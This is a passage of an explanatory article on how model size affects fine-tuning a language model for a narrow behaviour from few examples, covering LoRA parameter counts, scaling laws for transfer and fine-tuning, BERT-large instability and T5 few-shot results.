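# Model size and how easily a language model can be fine-tuned for a narrow behaviour from few examples

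## What it means for a behaviour to be easy to train in

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished language model on a small extra dataset so that the model picks up one specific behaviour, such as a writing style, a stance on some question, a response to a particular cue, or a single task like turning questions into database queries. Developers publish models with anywhere from under a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and anyone who wants a narrow behaviour has to choose a size. People disagree about which size makes fine-tuning easier, partly because they disagree about the facts and in good part because they use "easy" to mean different things.

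### How fine-tuning works

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size, so an "8B" model has about eight billion. Pre-training sets the parameters by making the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports about 36 trillion tokens for a family of models ranging from 0.6B to 235B. Developers then usually post-train the model to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

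Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts x paired with the desired responses y. It minimises the loss −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A response that the model already gives a high probability produces little loss, and so little change. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead generates its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes the well-rewarded responses more probable.

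Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. That can look extravagant, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes the point by comparing a terabit of weights with the gigabit or megabit of training data that the update has to represent. The usual economy is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

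W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 8. One of the two factors starts at zero, so the product is zero too and training begins from the unaltered model.

A and B together hold r(d + k) trainable values, compared with dk in W. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has a width of 12,288, so a square matrix in it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 196,608 values for that matrix, or 0.13 per cent of the full number. Qwen3-1.7B has a width of 2,048, so the same rank trains 32,768 values for a matrix of 4.2 million, or 0.78 per cent. The wider matrix therefore has six times as many trainable values but a sixth of the proportion. This makes the claim that large models need "smaller" updates ambiguous, because "smaller" could refer to either the number or the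 proportion.

### Two claims about size

One common claim is that smaller models are easier to steer. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper about software agents built on language models, argues that fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can add or fix a behaviour overnight instead of over weeks. The paper counts most models below 10 billion parameters as small. It also argues that a small model trained on one output format is better than a generalist that sometimes answers in another format and breaks the program reading its output.

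The case for small models is mainly about compute, and that part follows almost directly from arithmetic. Training takes roughly 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the compute to train on the same data. This is true whether or not the model learns the behaviour well, and how many examples it needs and how reliable it is afterwards are separate questions. The position paper also includes the opposing view that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task because its general grasp of language is better.

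The rival claim is that larger models learn complex functions more efficiently. Its best-known origin is a study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on web text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the larger models reached the same performance with fewer optimisation steps and fewer data points. But this result concerns pre-training and measures average loss over general text, whereas a complex function is one particular, difficult mapping from inputs to outputs. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens. The finding may well carry over to fine-tuning on complex functions, partly because pre-training can substitute for fine-tuning data (researchers measure this as "effective data transferred"), but that needs separate evidence.

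### Six meanings of "easy"

Leaving the computing bill aside, "easy to train in" has at least six meanings that an experimenter can measure:

1. The model needs few distinct examples to reach a set level. "Few" here means roughly ten to a thousand.
2. A small change to the weights is enough, whether one counts trained values or bytes.
3. Training succeeds even when the function is hard, for instance when the right output depends on several conditions at once.
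4. The behaviour stays narrow, and responses to unrelated prompts stay as they were.
5. The behaviour lasts when someone trains the model further on something else.
6. The model responds predictably to steering at run time, when an operator adds a direction (a steering vector) to its internal activations and leaves the weights alone.

A model can do very well on one of these and badly on another. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to raise a 7B Qwen2.5 model from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while training only 13 numbers, a tiny change to the weights. But the run went through 7,500 training problems three times, so the result is not evidence either way about learning from few examples.

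Fine-tuning can also succeed on the target task without being narrow in its effects. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four customers' tasks and scored every model on all four. Training on one task lowered the average score on each of the others, by 0.05 to 0.44. Three of the four tasks improved by 0.32 to 0.66 in the models trained on them, so scores on the target task alone would have made these behaviours look easy to train in.

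### Fewer examples or fewer steps

"Sample efficiency" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model needs fewer distinct examples, or that it needs fewer training steps over the examples it has. A step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. If each update uses a single example, 400 examples repeated for 128 epochs take 51,200 steps, the same number as 51,200 examples used once. Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate equations for data and steps, one in which loss falls as model size and the number of tokens grow, and another in which it falls as model size and the number of steps grow. The distinction matters more in fine-tuning, where a developer may have weeks of computer time but only 200 good examples.

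Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of training steps and varied how many distinct examples they used and how often they repeated them. The examples were worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Olmo3-7B trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat the same model trained for one epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests. Both runs took 51,200 steps, so the gain came from repeating a smaller set of examples.

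O'Neill and colleagues appear to have found the reverse. When they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh data from a set of 10,000, at the same total number of passes, loss on held-out examples fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average. Both sets are much larger than "few examples" suggests. Much of the conflict arises because the teams used different measures, and in both studies repetition raised held-out loss but often did not harm task performance. In the Baseten runs on 5,000 examples, held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then climbed, while the task score held steady or rose through eight. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw held-out loss rise as test accuracy improved. The kind of task matters too. A model must finish a solution to get it right, and Olmo3-7B finished only 24 per cent of its long solutions after one epoch, against 89 per cent after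 32.

With training fixed at a total of 51,200 steps, Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 96 per cent of the tokens in its training examples after eight epochs, against 92 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model memorised faster, though each model had its own learning rate, which also affects speed. The 4B model's average test score peaked at 29 per cent with eight epochs and fell to 12 per cent by 128. The 8B model's peaked at 38 per cent with sixteen epochs and was still 30 per cent at 128. The 4B model was easier to train if "easy" means fitting the examples in few passes, but the 8B model did better on the test.

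### Starting level, slope and ceiling

A learning curve plots performance against the number of distinct training examples. Three features describe most of it: the starting level before any fine-tuning, the slope (the gain per added example) and the ceiling where the curve flattens out. How easy a behaviour seems to train in can depend heavily on which feature one reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm wants a model to answer every complaint in a prescribed form, tests it on unseen complaints, and records how often the form is right.

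| Distinct examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 65% |
| 100 | 55% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 90% |

The large model finishes 20 points ahead, but the small model gains 60 points to the large one's 40 and improves twice as fast between 10 and 100 examples. The small model was therefore easier to train by points gained, but not by the share of failures that training removed. Its failures fell by two-thirds, from 90 per cent to 30, while the large model's fell by four-fifths, from 50 per cent to 10. If the firm needs 55 per cent, the small model takes 100 examples and the large one fewer than ten, mostly because the large one started at 50. If the firm needs 75 per cent, the small model does not reach that with any amount of data in the table.

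Real results can show the same pattern. Morris and colleagues report average scores on six mathematics benchmarks before and after full fine-tuning with RL. A 3B Qwen2.5 model improved from 32.7 to 48.0, and the 7B model from 40.3 to 55.2. The smaller model gained 15.3 points and the larger one 14.9, a difference too small to support any conclusion about slope. The larger model led by 7.6 points before training and by 7.2 points afterward.

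Slopes also depend on whether the drop in loss is measured in absolute or percentage terms. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, held-out loss fell by about 20 per cent on one task and about 8 per cent on another, with no visible difference between the 4B, 8B and 14B models. But the larger models started with lower loss, so their absolute drop was smaller.

### Why a model family is an imperfect experiment

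To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train several models that differ only in size. They normally use a model family instead, meaning models of several sizes from one developer and generation, but these models often differ in other ways too.

Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, for example, differ in more than size. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 27B model trained on 14 trillion tokens, the 12B on 12 trillion, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 1B on 2 trillion. The smallest model thus had a seventh of the largest one's data, but about four times as much per parameter. It also can't process images and handles shorter inputs. If the 1B model needs more examples to learn some behaviour, the cause could be its size or its smaller training set.

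Qwen3's pre-training is more uniform across sizes, but its post-training differs more. The Qwen Team put its largest models through several stages of supervised training and RL. It post-trained the models from 0.6B to 14B, and one 30B model, by distillation, which means training them to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, in this case a larger Qwen3 model. The published 14B and 32B assistants therefore differ in training recipe as well as size. Before any further fine-tuning, the small assistants probably show more assistant-like behaviour than they would have without a large teacher. Experiments can avoid this problem by starting from the base models, the versions before post-training, as Kopiczko and colleagues did. The difference in recipe hardly matters to a developer choosing between two published models, who has to take them as they are, but it matters a great deal for any claim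 that parameter count itself is the cause.

Even N can be counted in more than one way. The table that converts tokens into numbers holds nearly a third of the parameters in Gemma 3 1B, but only about a twentieth of those in the 27B model. Kaplan and colleagues excluded this table from N. Without it, the text-processing part of the 27B model is about 37 times the size of the 1B model's, not 27 times. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have both a total and an active count. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active. O'Neill and colleagues found that such models fell closest to the trend for ordinary models when their size was taken as the geometric mean of the two counts, which is about 10 billion here.

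*Pythia* (2023) describes the closest thing to a controlled family, a suite in which every size was trained on the same data in the same order. Other training settings still differ between sizes. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that the peak learning rate falls fivefold between the smallest models and the 1.4B model. It also leaves the 1B model out of its comparisons across sizes, partly because only that model was trained in a different number format.

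Most families also offer only one pre-training run at each size, so a difference between neighbouring sizes may be partly due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, but computing costs limited it to models of at most 410 million parameters, smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model. Comparing models from different families doesn't solve the problem, because developers' models also differ in ways other than size. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained values as Llama models to reach the same performance, a difference large enough to obscure many effects of size.

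## How pre-training in a larger model stands in for fine-tuning data

Kaplan and colleagues found that, in pre-training, a very large model reached a given loss on web text after processing almost 100 times fewer samples than the smallest model able to reach that loss. Those models had plenty of fresh text to train on.

For scarce text, the same paper points the other way. It gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

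L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

where N_c, D_c and the two exponents are constants. If D is small enough, the term D_c/D swamps the other one, N drops out, and a large model does no better than a small one. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Even their smallest dataset held 22 million tokens, and the equation fitted poorly there. Still, it implies that a developer with 200 examples would gain nothing from extra size if the model started from random weights. Any advantage has to come from what the larger model picked up in pre-training.

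### Pre-training measured in characters of Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pre-training can replace. They trained models on Python code, with model sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. Some models started from random weights, some were first pre-trained on 24 billion characters of English text, and others were first pre-trained on an equal mix of text and other programming languages. The team varied the amount of Python and stopped each run when the model's performance was best.

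Take a model that read English first and then reached some loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from random weights needs more Python to reach the same loss. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. Across the runs it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

with k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38 for the step from English to Python. N leaves out the embedding parameters. The formula holds only when data is scarce, which the paper defines as at most a tenth of the Python that would bring a model of that size to 99 per cent of the performance it could reach with unlimited Python.

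Dividing by D_F shows how many times over pre-training multiplies the dataset. Because D_T is far larger than D_F in this regime,

multiplier = (D_F + D_T)/D_F ≈ k · N^β / (D_F)^(1−α).

For a dataset of 300,000 characters, about as much as 300 examples of 1,000 characters each, the denominator, 300,000^0.82, is about 31,000. For a model of 100 million parameters, N^0.38 is about 1,100, so the numerator is about 2.1 × 10⁷ and the multiplier is about 670. For a model of 1 billion parameters, N^0.38 is about 2,630 and the multiplier is about 1,600. The small model therefore performs as if it had been trained from scratch on about 200 million characters of Python, and the large one on about 480 million. These figures are rough. For a 40-million-parameter model on the same dataset, the formula gives a multiplier of about 475, while the paper's measured curves give roughly 1,000.

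The multiplier shrinks as the dataset grows, falling for the 1B model from 1,600 to about 37 at 30 million characters. Pre-training therefore helps most when data is scarce. A model ten times larger gets 10^0.38, or 2.4, times as much benefit from pre-training at any dataset size.

Much of that benefit is present at the very start of fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python, and got the equivalent of 370 million characters of training from scratch. With 300 characters instead of one, the estimate was only 2.8 times larger. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the fit by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data. But it suggests that larger models start fine-tuning from a considerably higher level of performance.

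### Ten times the size for a hundred times the data

The paper's best-known claim is that a tenfold increase in model size is worth about a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. The derivation takes one line. Ten times the parameters multiply D_T by 10^0.38, and C times the data multiply it by C^0.18. Setting the two equal gives

C = 10^(0.38/0.18) ≈ 129,

which the paper rounds to 100 by treating β as twice α. By this reckoning, a 1B model with 300,000 characters of Python has the same D_T as a 100M model with about 39 million.

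D_T compares each model with a model of the same size trained from scratch, so the 100M and 1B models have different baselines. Equal values of D_T mean equal loss only if both baselines would reach the same loss on the same data. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that the larger model needs about a hundredth of the examples. The condition roughly holds where data is so scarce that extra size doesn't help a model trained from scratch, and the paper's curves have long flat stretches of this kind. Elsewhere, comparing how many examples the two models need also requires a formula for from-scratch loss. Hernandez and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's equation to their Python runs, but the fit was too poor to build on.

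The exchange rate also depends heavily on the pre-training data. For models pre-trained on the mix of text and code, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096, so the same calculation makes a tenfold increase in size worth about 9,000 times the data. The ratio rose because extra Python added less to D_T for models that had already learned a lot about programming, so matching the effect of a larger model took far more of it. Size itself was no more valuable than before. The same effect inflates several of the later ratios.

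There are other reasons for caution. The models learned to continue Python files, which is quite different from learning to respond to prompts in a particular way. Their training settings came from work on English text, and on the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished warming up.

Later work has kept the concept of effective data transferred, but the constants change with the field. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) refitted the law to models that classify heart recordings and found data exponents between 1.78 and 2.59 on three of its datasets. An exponent above 1 means the multiplier grows with the dataset, whereas it shrank for Python. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses transferred data to choose between fine-tuning datasets, but it holds model size constant, so it can't test the size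 exponent.

### When pre-training gets in the way

Pre-training can also hurt. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues got better results from 1M-parameter models that started from random weights than from ones pre-trained on English. The pre-trained models still did worse with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pre-training leaves the weights in a state that further training can't easily change. Better tuning might have fixed the problem, and they left open whether large models would behave the same way.

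A developer with a few hundred examples is far from this regime. For bigger models, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model for one language from scratch with fine-tuning a checkpoint already trained on many languages. Fine-tuning gave better results below about 144 billion tokens, and training from scratch did above about 283 billion. Between those points, the result depended on the language. Ossification is therefore a poor reason to avoid a large model for a narrow behaviour, and in the Python experiments the smallest models were the ones affected.

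### A formula for the loss itself

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did without the from-scratch comparison and fitted the loss of the fine-tuned model directly. They pre-trained their own models of 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B, with the same data and settings at every size, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between published models. One set of models read English and German and the other English and Chinese. The team then fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news articles, and found that the loss followed

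L = A / (N^α · D^β) + E,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss that neither a larger model nor more data can remove. The letters have swapped roles since Hernandez and colleagues: α now belongs to model size and β to data.

In this formula every model has the same yardstick, so it does give the number of examples that a larger model saves. Two models reach the same loss when N₁^α · D₁^β = N₂^α · D₂^β. Rearranged, this is

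D₁/D₂ = (N₂/N₁)^(α/β),

so a model ten times larger needs 10^(α/β) times fewer examples. The last column below applies this to the exponents that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Task | Method | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Data saved by tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | about 2,900× |
| English to German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | about 28,000× |
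| English to Chinese | Full tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | about 270× |
| English to Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | about 2.5 trillion× |
| Summarisation | Full tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | about 570× |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | about 4,600× |

These numbers are too unreliable for planning a dataset. The LoRA runs used between 8,000 and 100,000 examples, a 12.5-fold range, so a 28,000-fold saving lies far outside what was tested. The figures in the trillions come from dividing by a β close to zero. With β = 0.025, ten times the data removes less than 6 per cent of the reducible loss (the part above E), while ten times the parameters would remove about half. Within the range tested, a larger model helped more than a larger dataset did, and with LoRA on the Chinese task extra data hardly helped at all.

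The formula also assumes that the slope is the same for every model size. Because β is a single number, ten times the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss from a small model as from a large one, which is 29 per cent for full tuning on the German task. In absolute terms the 1B model gains about three times as much as the 8B model, because it has about three times as much reducible loss left. Model size can change only the level of the curve, so the law can't show whether large or small models get proportionally more out of each added example.

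Zhang and colleagues tested this multiplicative form against an additive one, in which size and data each contribute a separate term to the loss. For changes in model size, the multiplicative form predicted held-out results better on both translation tasks, and the two forms did almost equally well on summarisation. But the additive form also has a single data exponent, so the comparison doesn't show whether one exponent is enough.

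The fit is weakest for the largest model. Zhang and colleagues fitted the constants on models from 1B to 8B and held out 16B as a test. Some of the 16B predictions were far off, especially for LoRA and prompt tuning on the Chinese task. Part of the error came from the 16B English-Chinese model itself, which had been unstable in pre-training and was already worse than expected before fine-tuning. The rest may come from fitting a curve to only four sizes. Because the exponents were fitted over an eightfold range of sizes, applying them to a tenfold increase already goes beyond the data.

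### Which tuning method suits how much data

The same experiments compared full tuning with LoRA and with prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a short sequence of extra input vectors placed before the prompt. Full tuning had the largest data exponent on all three tasks, so it gains the most as the dataset grows and should eventually overtake the other two. Zhang and colleagues advise trying prompt tuning or LoRA with a few thousand examples, LoRA with somewhat more, and full tuning with millions. The crossover points varied too much between tasks to predict one task's from another's.

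Most of these crossovers are extrapolations, because the team ran full tuning on at least 100,000 examples (a million for Chinese) and the two lighter methods on at most 100,000. O'Neill and colleagues compared methods on the same 5,000 examples, where the advice above would favour the lighter ones. Full tuning reached a loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA kept a median 98 per cent of full tuning's improvement. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give) at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B. O'Neill and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 64 against Zhang's usual 4 and searched for a good learning rate at every model size, which probably explains some of the disagreement. At this scale the choice of method looks less important than the choice of model.

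### Whether the newer laws agree

*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (Fu and Zhan, 2026) is the closest recent match to Zhang's experiment, though its models are much smaller. Fu and Zhan fine-tuned five BERT models, a family of text encoders from 2018, to find the passage that answers a search query. The models had 0.5 million to 86 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and the datasets had 5,000 to 320,000 distinct query-passage pairs. Fu and Zhan reused each dataset until the model began to overfit and recorded the lowest held-out loss. The multiplicative form again fitted best, explaining 99 per cent of the variance across 35 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 96 per cent for the additive form and 88 per cent for Kaplan's.

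So there is support for the shape of the law, but estimates of how much fine-tuning data a larger model can replace differ widely. Fu and Zhan found a size exponent of 0.161 and a data exponent of 0.206, which means that making a model ten times larger has the same effect as using about six times as much data. For full tuning in Zhang's experiments, the equivalent was hundreds or thousands of times as much data. The two studies differ in task, training objective and range of model sizes, and any of these could explain the gap.

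The experiment could check the sixfold saving, at least in part. A model with 86 million parameters reached a loss of 0.690 after 1,300 training steps on about 20,000 pairs, while one with 26 million parameters needed 4,000 steps and about 40,000 pairs to reach a worse loss of 0.720. In this study, the larger models needed fewer examples and fewer training steps.

O'Neill and colleagues fitted a trend with model size across six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, each trained on 5,000 examples. The exponents were 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full tuning, with wide margins of error. These are close to Zhang's translation figures, and in both studies the exponent is larger for full tuning. O'Neill and colleagues also found that tripling the data gave the same percentage gain at 4B, 8B and 14B. This is consistent with a data exponent that doesn't change with model size, though only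 over a narrow range of sizes.

Research on pre-training gives some reason to doubt that the exponent stays constant over a wider range. *Predictable Scale* (2025), drawing on about 1,000 trained models, proposes a law in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) adds a single exponent that ties size and data together, because additive laws predict the loss poorly at the edges of the tested range. A large model with very little data is at one of those edges. Neither paper concerns fine-tuning, so they don't contradict Zhang's results, but they are a reason to be careful about extrapolating from them.

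How much size matters also depends on whether the test resembles the training data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models on 10.7 million choices that people made in psychology experiments, so that the models would predict such choices. Before fine-tuning, the 14B Qwen3 model predicted choices better than the 0.6B one by 0.084 nats. Afterwards the gap was 0.019, because the small model had improved by 0.203 and the large one by 0.138. With that much data, fine-tuning had nearly made up for the difference in pre-training. But this was on kinds of experiment that were in the training data, where the eight models that could be compared most fairly differed by no more than 0.028. On other kinds, they differed by up to 0.244, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

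*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it used LoRA to teach new information to five sizes of Qwen2.5. Validation loss fell with a size exponent of 0.250, but the exponents on three tests outside the training distribution were only 0.083 to 0.151. Larger models did better on unfamiliar tests in both studies, but that advantage was smaller than the one on familiar material in this study and larger in the other. Since one study concerns human choices and the other new knowledge, there may be no general rule.

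### Loss, and thousands of examples

All these laws predict loss, whereas a developer wants to know how often the model does the right thing. Sometimes the two are closely related. In Fu and Zhan's experiment, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by search quality. Zhang and colleagues also found a close match in most cases. One exception was full tuning on the German task, where their size exponent was highest. The correlation between loss and translation quality as model size varied was only −0.18 there, but it would be near −1 if loss were a reliable guide to quality. The 2,900-fold saving in the table is measured by loss, and there is little sign that it would carry over to translation quality.

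Comparisons between model families are even riskier. O'Neill and colleagues evaluated models before any fine-tuning and found that on some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size, but the judge graded their answers lower. Within a single model and training recipe, lower loss did tend to go with better performance.

The other gap is the amount of data. Hernandez and colleagues came closest to a few hundred examples, but they used raw Python. The smallest fine-tuning sets had 8,000 examples in Zhang's experiments and 5,000 in both O'Neill's and Fu and Zhan's, while Zhang's full tuning used up to 25 million. Applying these curves to 50 or 200 examples of a prescribed style means extrapolating to sets at least 25 times smaller than any these three teams tested, so direct tests with that few labelled examples are better evidence.

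*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) used very small datasets, of 10 to 1,100 tokens. The data exponent ranged from 0.059 for recent mathematics papers to 0.228 for the genome of a house cat. If the size exponent were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model ten times larger would need about 20 times less data for the genome and about 120,000 times less for the mathematics. But Barnett used a single 2.8B Pythia model and varied only how long it had pre-trained. An early version of the study also included model size, which Barnett dropped because fitting a law in three variables would have taken more runs than the budget allowed.

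## What happens with tens or hundreds of labelled examples

The first direct tests on small labelled datasets suggested that large models were harder to fine-tune. Many of these tests used BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version of the text encoder BERT. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four standard tasks, changing only two random seeds between runs. One seed set the starting values of a new output layer with 2,048 weights, and the other set the order of the training examples. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 on a 100-point scale. On three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 examples, the standard deviation was 6 to 10 points, partly because some runs did no better than always giving the most common label.

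### Why BERT-large kept failing

The smaller BERT-base didn't have this problem, so one possible explanation was that larger models need more data. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested this in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and training BERT-large with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. But when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on the third. The shortage of examples therefore didn't cause the failures, though it did lower average scores.

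The failed runs' training loss stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss from guessing between two labels at even odds, so they hadn't overfitted either. The gradients, which determine how far and in which direction each weight moves, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so training changed little outside the top layers.

Much of the trouble came from one omission in BERT's original training code. The Adam optimiser sets the size of each update using running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero and are therefore too low early on, so at step t Adam normally multiplies the update by

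√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

BERT's code left out this correction, which multiplies each update by about 0.15 at step 10 and 0.31 at step 100. Without it, updates are more than six times too large at step 10 and about three times too large at step 100. In batches of 16, three passes over 1,000 examples take 188 steps, and the factor is still only 0.41 at the last one. Most steps in a run on a large dataset come after this stage, which is why the fault was mistaken for a shortage of data.

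Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. Without the correction, 48 per cent of their runs scored below 55 per cent on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 50 per cent. They also found that longer training could make up for much of the problem. With 1,000 examples from MNLI, a larger dataset for the same kind of task, BERT-large averaged 52.2 per cent after three passes through the data and 67.5 per cent after longer training.

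Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow recommended restoring the correction and making 20 passes over the training data. This raised BERT-large's average on RTE from 50.9 to 67.3 per cent, enough to reverse a comparison with a smaller model that scored 60 per cent. BERT-base coped with the old defaults, so the early failures are better evidence that large models tolerate bad settings less well. They are only weak evidence that large models need more examples.

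Large models may also vary between runs in ways that average scores don't show. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pre-trained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times. On MNLI, two fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained model gave different predictions on 7.2 per cent of test cases at the smallest size and 8.6 per cent at the largest. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size. A developer who fine-tunes the large model twice could therefore get the same score but different predictions on about one case in twelve. This matters if the behaviour has to hold on particular inputs, but it doesn't make the large model worse overall. MNLI is a large dataset, so this result may not carry over to a few hundred examples.

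### Where examples can replace parameters

Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, varied both model size and the number of examples. They fine-tuned T5, Google's text-to-text model, at 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. For each model size and each of 12 tasks, they drew five random samples each of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, and trained on each sample with eight combinations of settings, producing 7,680 models in all.

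Larger models did better on every task. Extra examples also helped on the nine of the twelve tasks that involved classification, multiple choice or finding an answer in a supplied passage. On these nine, the 800M model with four times the data was almost always competitive with the 3B model, so quadrupling the examples helped about as much as quadrupling the parameters. Some of the fine-tuning laws for loss imply that matching that increase in parameters would take hundreds or thousands of times as many examples.

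The other three tasks were open question answering, in which the model gets a question with no passage and no answer options. Extra examples barely changed the scores on these tasks. On TriviaQA, going from 32 to 2,048 examples changed the score by less than 2 points, while each increase in model size, from 250M to 800M to 3B parameters, roughly doubled it.

The table compares the 800M model with GPT-3, which was prompted with at most 64 examples and not fine-tuned. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in SQuAD 2 it takes its answer from a passage. The last two columns give scores for open question answering.

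| Model and examples | BoolQ | SQuAD 2 | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 800M, 32 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| T5 800M, 128 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| T5 800M, 512 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| T5 800M, 2,048 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompted | 77.5 | 69.8 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

With 512 examples, the small model overtakes GPT-3, which is more than 200 times its size, on the first two tasks. But the small model was fine-tuned while GPT-3 was only prompted, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 might well have stayed ahead. The exact break-even points are also out of date, since both small and large models have improved a lot since 2021.

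The effect of task format is more likely to last, because Kirstain and colleagues compared formats on the same questions. When they removed the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets, most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared. When they gave the model a passage or a list of candidates for Natural Questions, extra examples began to help. Their explanation is that a model can learn a strategy such as elimination from a few hundred examples, whereas an open question requires a fact that the model must already have stored, unless one of the examples happens to supply it.

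Translation shows a similar divide. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on 32 sentence pairs spread over ten translation directions. The fine-tuned model matched or beat three general-purpose assistants of similar size across eleven directions. Increasing the training set to 1,024 pairs added about 2 points on COMET, a 100-point measure of translation quality, and increasing it to about 75,000 added only another half point. All of these directions involved languages that Llama-2 had seen in pre-training. For Icelandic and Hausa, which were almost absent from its pre-training data, 1,024 pairs brought only modest gains, and the translations often strayed far from the meaning of the source.

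So 32 examples could elicit an ability that the model already had, but 1,024 weren't enough to teach it a new language. The curves for Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B had a similar shape to the 7B model's. If both sizes of a model already have the ability, a few dozen examples may be enough for either, and the larger one's advantage will then mostly be better output.

Small datasets can also leave the task ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained only on translation into English did much worse when asked to translate out of it, often repeating the English source sentence. Even a set of 1,024 examples also fit the wrong rule, "write English".

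### Comparing sizes within one family

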